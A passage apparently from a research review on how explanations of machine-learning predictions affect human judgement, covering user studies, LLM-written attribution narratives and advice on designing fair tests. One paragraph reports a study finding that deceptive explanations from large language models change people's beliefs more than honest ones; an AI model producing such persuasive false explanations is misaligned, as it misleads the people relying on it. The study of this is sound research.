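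The result applies less to a model that fits its training data almost perfectly, because it would rarely be wrong about a training example and the warning would hardly ever appear. Examples from outside the training data would avoid this problem. In an earlier study by Wang and Yin, examples did worse than feature scores. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the study showing only examples that the model had classified correctly, so people couldn't see where it failed.

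It also explains why examples did better here than in the sentiment study, where the sample reviews did not reveal any mistake by the classifier.

The study was small, and Chen and colleagues describe its statistics as exploratory. Compared with working alone, the improvement from examples was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and just short of significant for income (p = 0.07). People had also seen the cases before, which might have helped them the second time. That would apply equally to both kinds of explanation, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than the comparison with working alone.

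Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred the feature scores, ten preferred the examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred the scores, seven had done better with the examples. Some liked the coloured words because they made reading faster, while others complained that the colours made them "think less".

Research on other kinds of explanation has not shown that one is clearly best either. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano analysed two controlled studies, on loan approval and on screening job candidates, that compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of a whole model. They say it is still unclear whether any type consistently helps people make better decisions.

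### Explanations in prose

The largest test of attribution narratives involved no people. Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,730 judgements, and the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two language models that had written the narratives. The narratives explained forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use over 60 weeks. In the comparisons below, the judges had the input data and SHAP values in both conditions, so the narrative was the only difference:

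| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

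The differences in the first four rows are not significant, but the error-estimation tasks were poor tests. The judges had to choose among four sizes of error, and one of the four was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks. Always choosing that answer would have been right 48% of the time, which is better than the judges did with or without a narrative. The SHAP values didn't clearly help with this task, so a text that restates them was unlikely to help. The results are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

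In the study's placebo experiment, some judges received a narrative written about a different week. Their accuracy was 45.8%. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.95 with the right narrative, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence whatever the text contains. But the effect is small, and for the wrong narrative it just missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not raise confidence significantly.

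The researchers created the unreliable forecasts by altering the household's past electricity use so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, and with them the judges noticed only half as many bad forecasts. This was the only significant effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues describe it as a loss of ability, but the judges had also become more willing to call good forecasts reliable. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad, measured by $d'$, was about 1.1 in both conditions, so the narratives seem to have made them less suspicious without much affecting their skill. Either effect is harmful when someone relies on a reader to catch bad forecasts.

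#### Free text for crowd workers and journalists

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested free-text explanations in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. In the study, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists rated how truthful eight news items were, before and after seeing a rating from a simulated AI system. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a short explanation in prose. The system was wrong about two of the items.

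| Accuracy | Alone | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI system | 75% | – |

These figures combine all three versions. According to Schmitt and colleagues, free-text explanations helped crowd workers the most and brought them close to the journalists' level. The gap between the two groups was not significant with free text, but this is weak evidence that they performed similarly, because only ten journalists saw that version and even a fairly large gap could have gone undetected. The gap was also not significant among the eight journalists and 134 crowd workers who saw only the rating (p = 0.06).

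More importantly, people wrote these explanations, partly from summaries on fact-checking websites. The explanations were not attribution narratives, and they could contain evidence that was missing from the article. Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might produce. A reader who learns why a claim is false can judge the claim without understanding the AI system. The study therefore supports giving people relevant outside knowledge, but it provides little evidence on whether importance scores written as prose help them.

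Highlights and free text both significantly raised crowd workers' trust in the system, with no significant difference between the two. Crowd workers and journalists both followed the system less on the two items that it rated wrongly than on the others, but crowd workers followed it more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues warn that explanations can lead crowd workers to trust the system blindly. The comparison with journalists can't establish this, because it doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the rating itself.

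### Explanations that conflict with beliefs

Seven of the eight people Qu and colleagues interviewed accepted the phenomena that agreed with their rules of thumb and rejected the others. Qu and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but trust is calibrated only if it follows how often the system is right, which the interviews didn't measure. The habit could be harmful for unintuitive features, because people most need the explanations that disagree with their rules of thumb. Someone who expects liars to avoid naming places, for example, would reject a correct explanation of why "Chicago" suggests a lie.

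In the study by Chen and colleagues, some participants rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as how much weight it gave one feature. Others followed a wrong prediction although the explanation made no sense to them. In the biography task, people who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer ten times with LIME. In four of those cases they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway. People can therefore rely too much on a model even when its explanation confuses them, perhaps because they assume that the model is right for reasons they can't see.

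Professionals face similar conflicts at work. In a field experiment by Wan and colleagues, employment counsellors used a model that predicts which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. If explanations do draw too much attention to features that conflict with a counsellor's beliefs, the display has to explain the surprising feature correctly and also show how much the other features matter. Otherwise, the counsellor may give too much weight to the feature that needed the longest explanation.

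### Designing a fair test

#### Include artefacts

A fair test needs features that people should reject, such as "posting" in the newsgroup classifier. If half the features in a test are real and half are artefacts, researchers can measure how well people tell them apart:

$$D = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{real}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{artefact})$$

Someone who accepts 90% of both the real features and the artefacts has a $D$ of 0, while someone who accepts 80% of the real features and 30% of the artefacts has a $D$ of 0.5. A test with only real features would rank the first person higher.

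Artefacts might also change which tool looks best. A pie chart for "posting" would be 99% one colour, so the word would look like excellent evidence. Sample messages would show that the word comes from the header and has nothing to do with religion. Label shares alone did well when the answer was always "yes", but they could do badly here, and examples could do better. Nobody has tested this prediction.

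#### Include wrong explanations

User studies should also show participants false explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A persuasive explanation is therefore not necessarily a good one, and a study that uses only true explanations can't show whether people would have believed false ones just as readily.

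The researchers can vary the feature and the explanation separately, and ask both whether the model should use the word and whether the stated reason is right:

| Feature | Explanation | Should the model use it? | Is the reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Problems" | Satisfied buyers write that they had none | Yes | Yes |
| "Problems" | People who had trouble before are easier to please | Yes | No |
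| "Posting" | It appears in headers that are common in one group | No | Yes |
| "Posting" | Atheists spend more time in online discussions | No | No |

Each participant should see only one explanation of a given word. The false reasons have to sound as natural as the true ones and be about as long, and someone has to check against the data that they are false. Participants also need material that helps them tell which reasons are true, such as phrases with counts or a sample of reviews. Otherwise the second question only measures which reasons sound better.

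A placebo, such as the explanation of a different word, shows how much of any effect comes from just having a text to read. It works best when the mismatch isn't obvious. Readers would easily notice if the explanation of "towels" replaced that of "luxury", but the two reasons for "problems" differ only in content, so swapping them would be harder to notice.

#### Separate the explanation from the answer

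An explanation can improve people's answers just by giving away the model's prediction. One way to avoid this is to hide which answer each word supports. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an early study with the Chicago hotel reviews, showed one group the ten most important words in a review, all highlighted in the same colour so that they didn't reveal whether the classifier thought the review was fake. Other groups saw the most similar fake review and the most similar genuine review from the training data, or only the review itself.

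In a test of single features, it is simpler to tell all participants the direction at the start, for example that "problems" predicts positive reviews. The study would then measure what the phrases, examples or narratives add, and a pie chart could no longer score best just by showing the direction.

#### Measure decisions

Ratings and preferences still matter, because people won't use a tool they dislike. But they can differ from performance in either direction, as they did for the label shares and the LIME scores.

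Three kinds of decision are suitable for testing explanations of unintuitive features. The first is predicting how the model will react to a new text. For example, after reading an explanation of "problems", participants could say whether the word raises or lowers the predicted probability in the sentence "I had nothing but problems". The classifier works on single words, so the correct answer is that it raises the probability. People who think the model recognises the phrase "no problems" will get this wrong, even if they can explain why buyers use that phrase.

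In the second kind of study, participants decide which features to remove from a model. The researchers then retrain the model without those features and test it on data from another source. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used crowd workers' votes to choose the features. The score is the model's performance, so nobody has to judge whether the participants' reasons sound sensible.

In the third, participants decide whether to follow individual predictions, some of which are wrong. Researchers should report results for right and wrong predictions separately, as Chen and colleagues did, because an explanation that only makes people more trusting will help them when the prediction is right and hurt them when it is wrong. The overall result then depends on how many wrong predictions the test includes, and LIME would have looked better in a test with fewer.

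#### Recruit enough of the right people

Differences between explanations are often modest, so a fair test has to be large. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct answers expected with two explanations, a common formula gives the number of independent judgements needed for each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With this many judgements, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 60% to 70%, $n$ is about 350. But judgements by the same person are not independent. If each person judges four words and that person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, $n$ rises by 30% to about 460, or 115 people for each version, whereas Qu and colleagues had 50.

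The participants should also resemble the intended readers, because a result from one group may not hold for another. One AI system helped crowd workers considerably but journalists hardly at all. Results from crowd workers may also not hold for doctors and other specialists, who know more about the subject and may have firmer expectations that a surprising feature would contradict.
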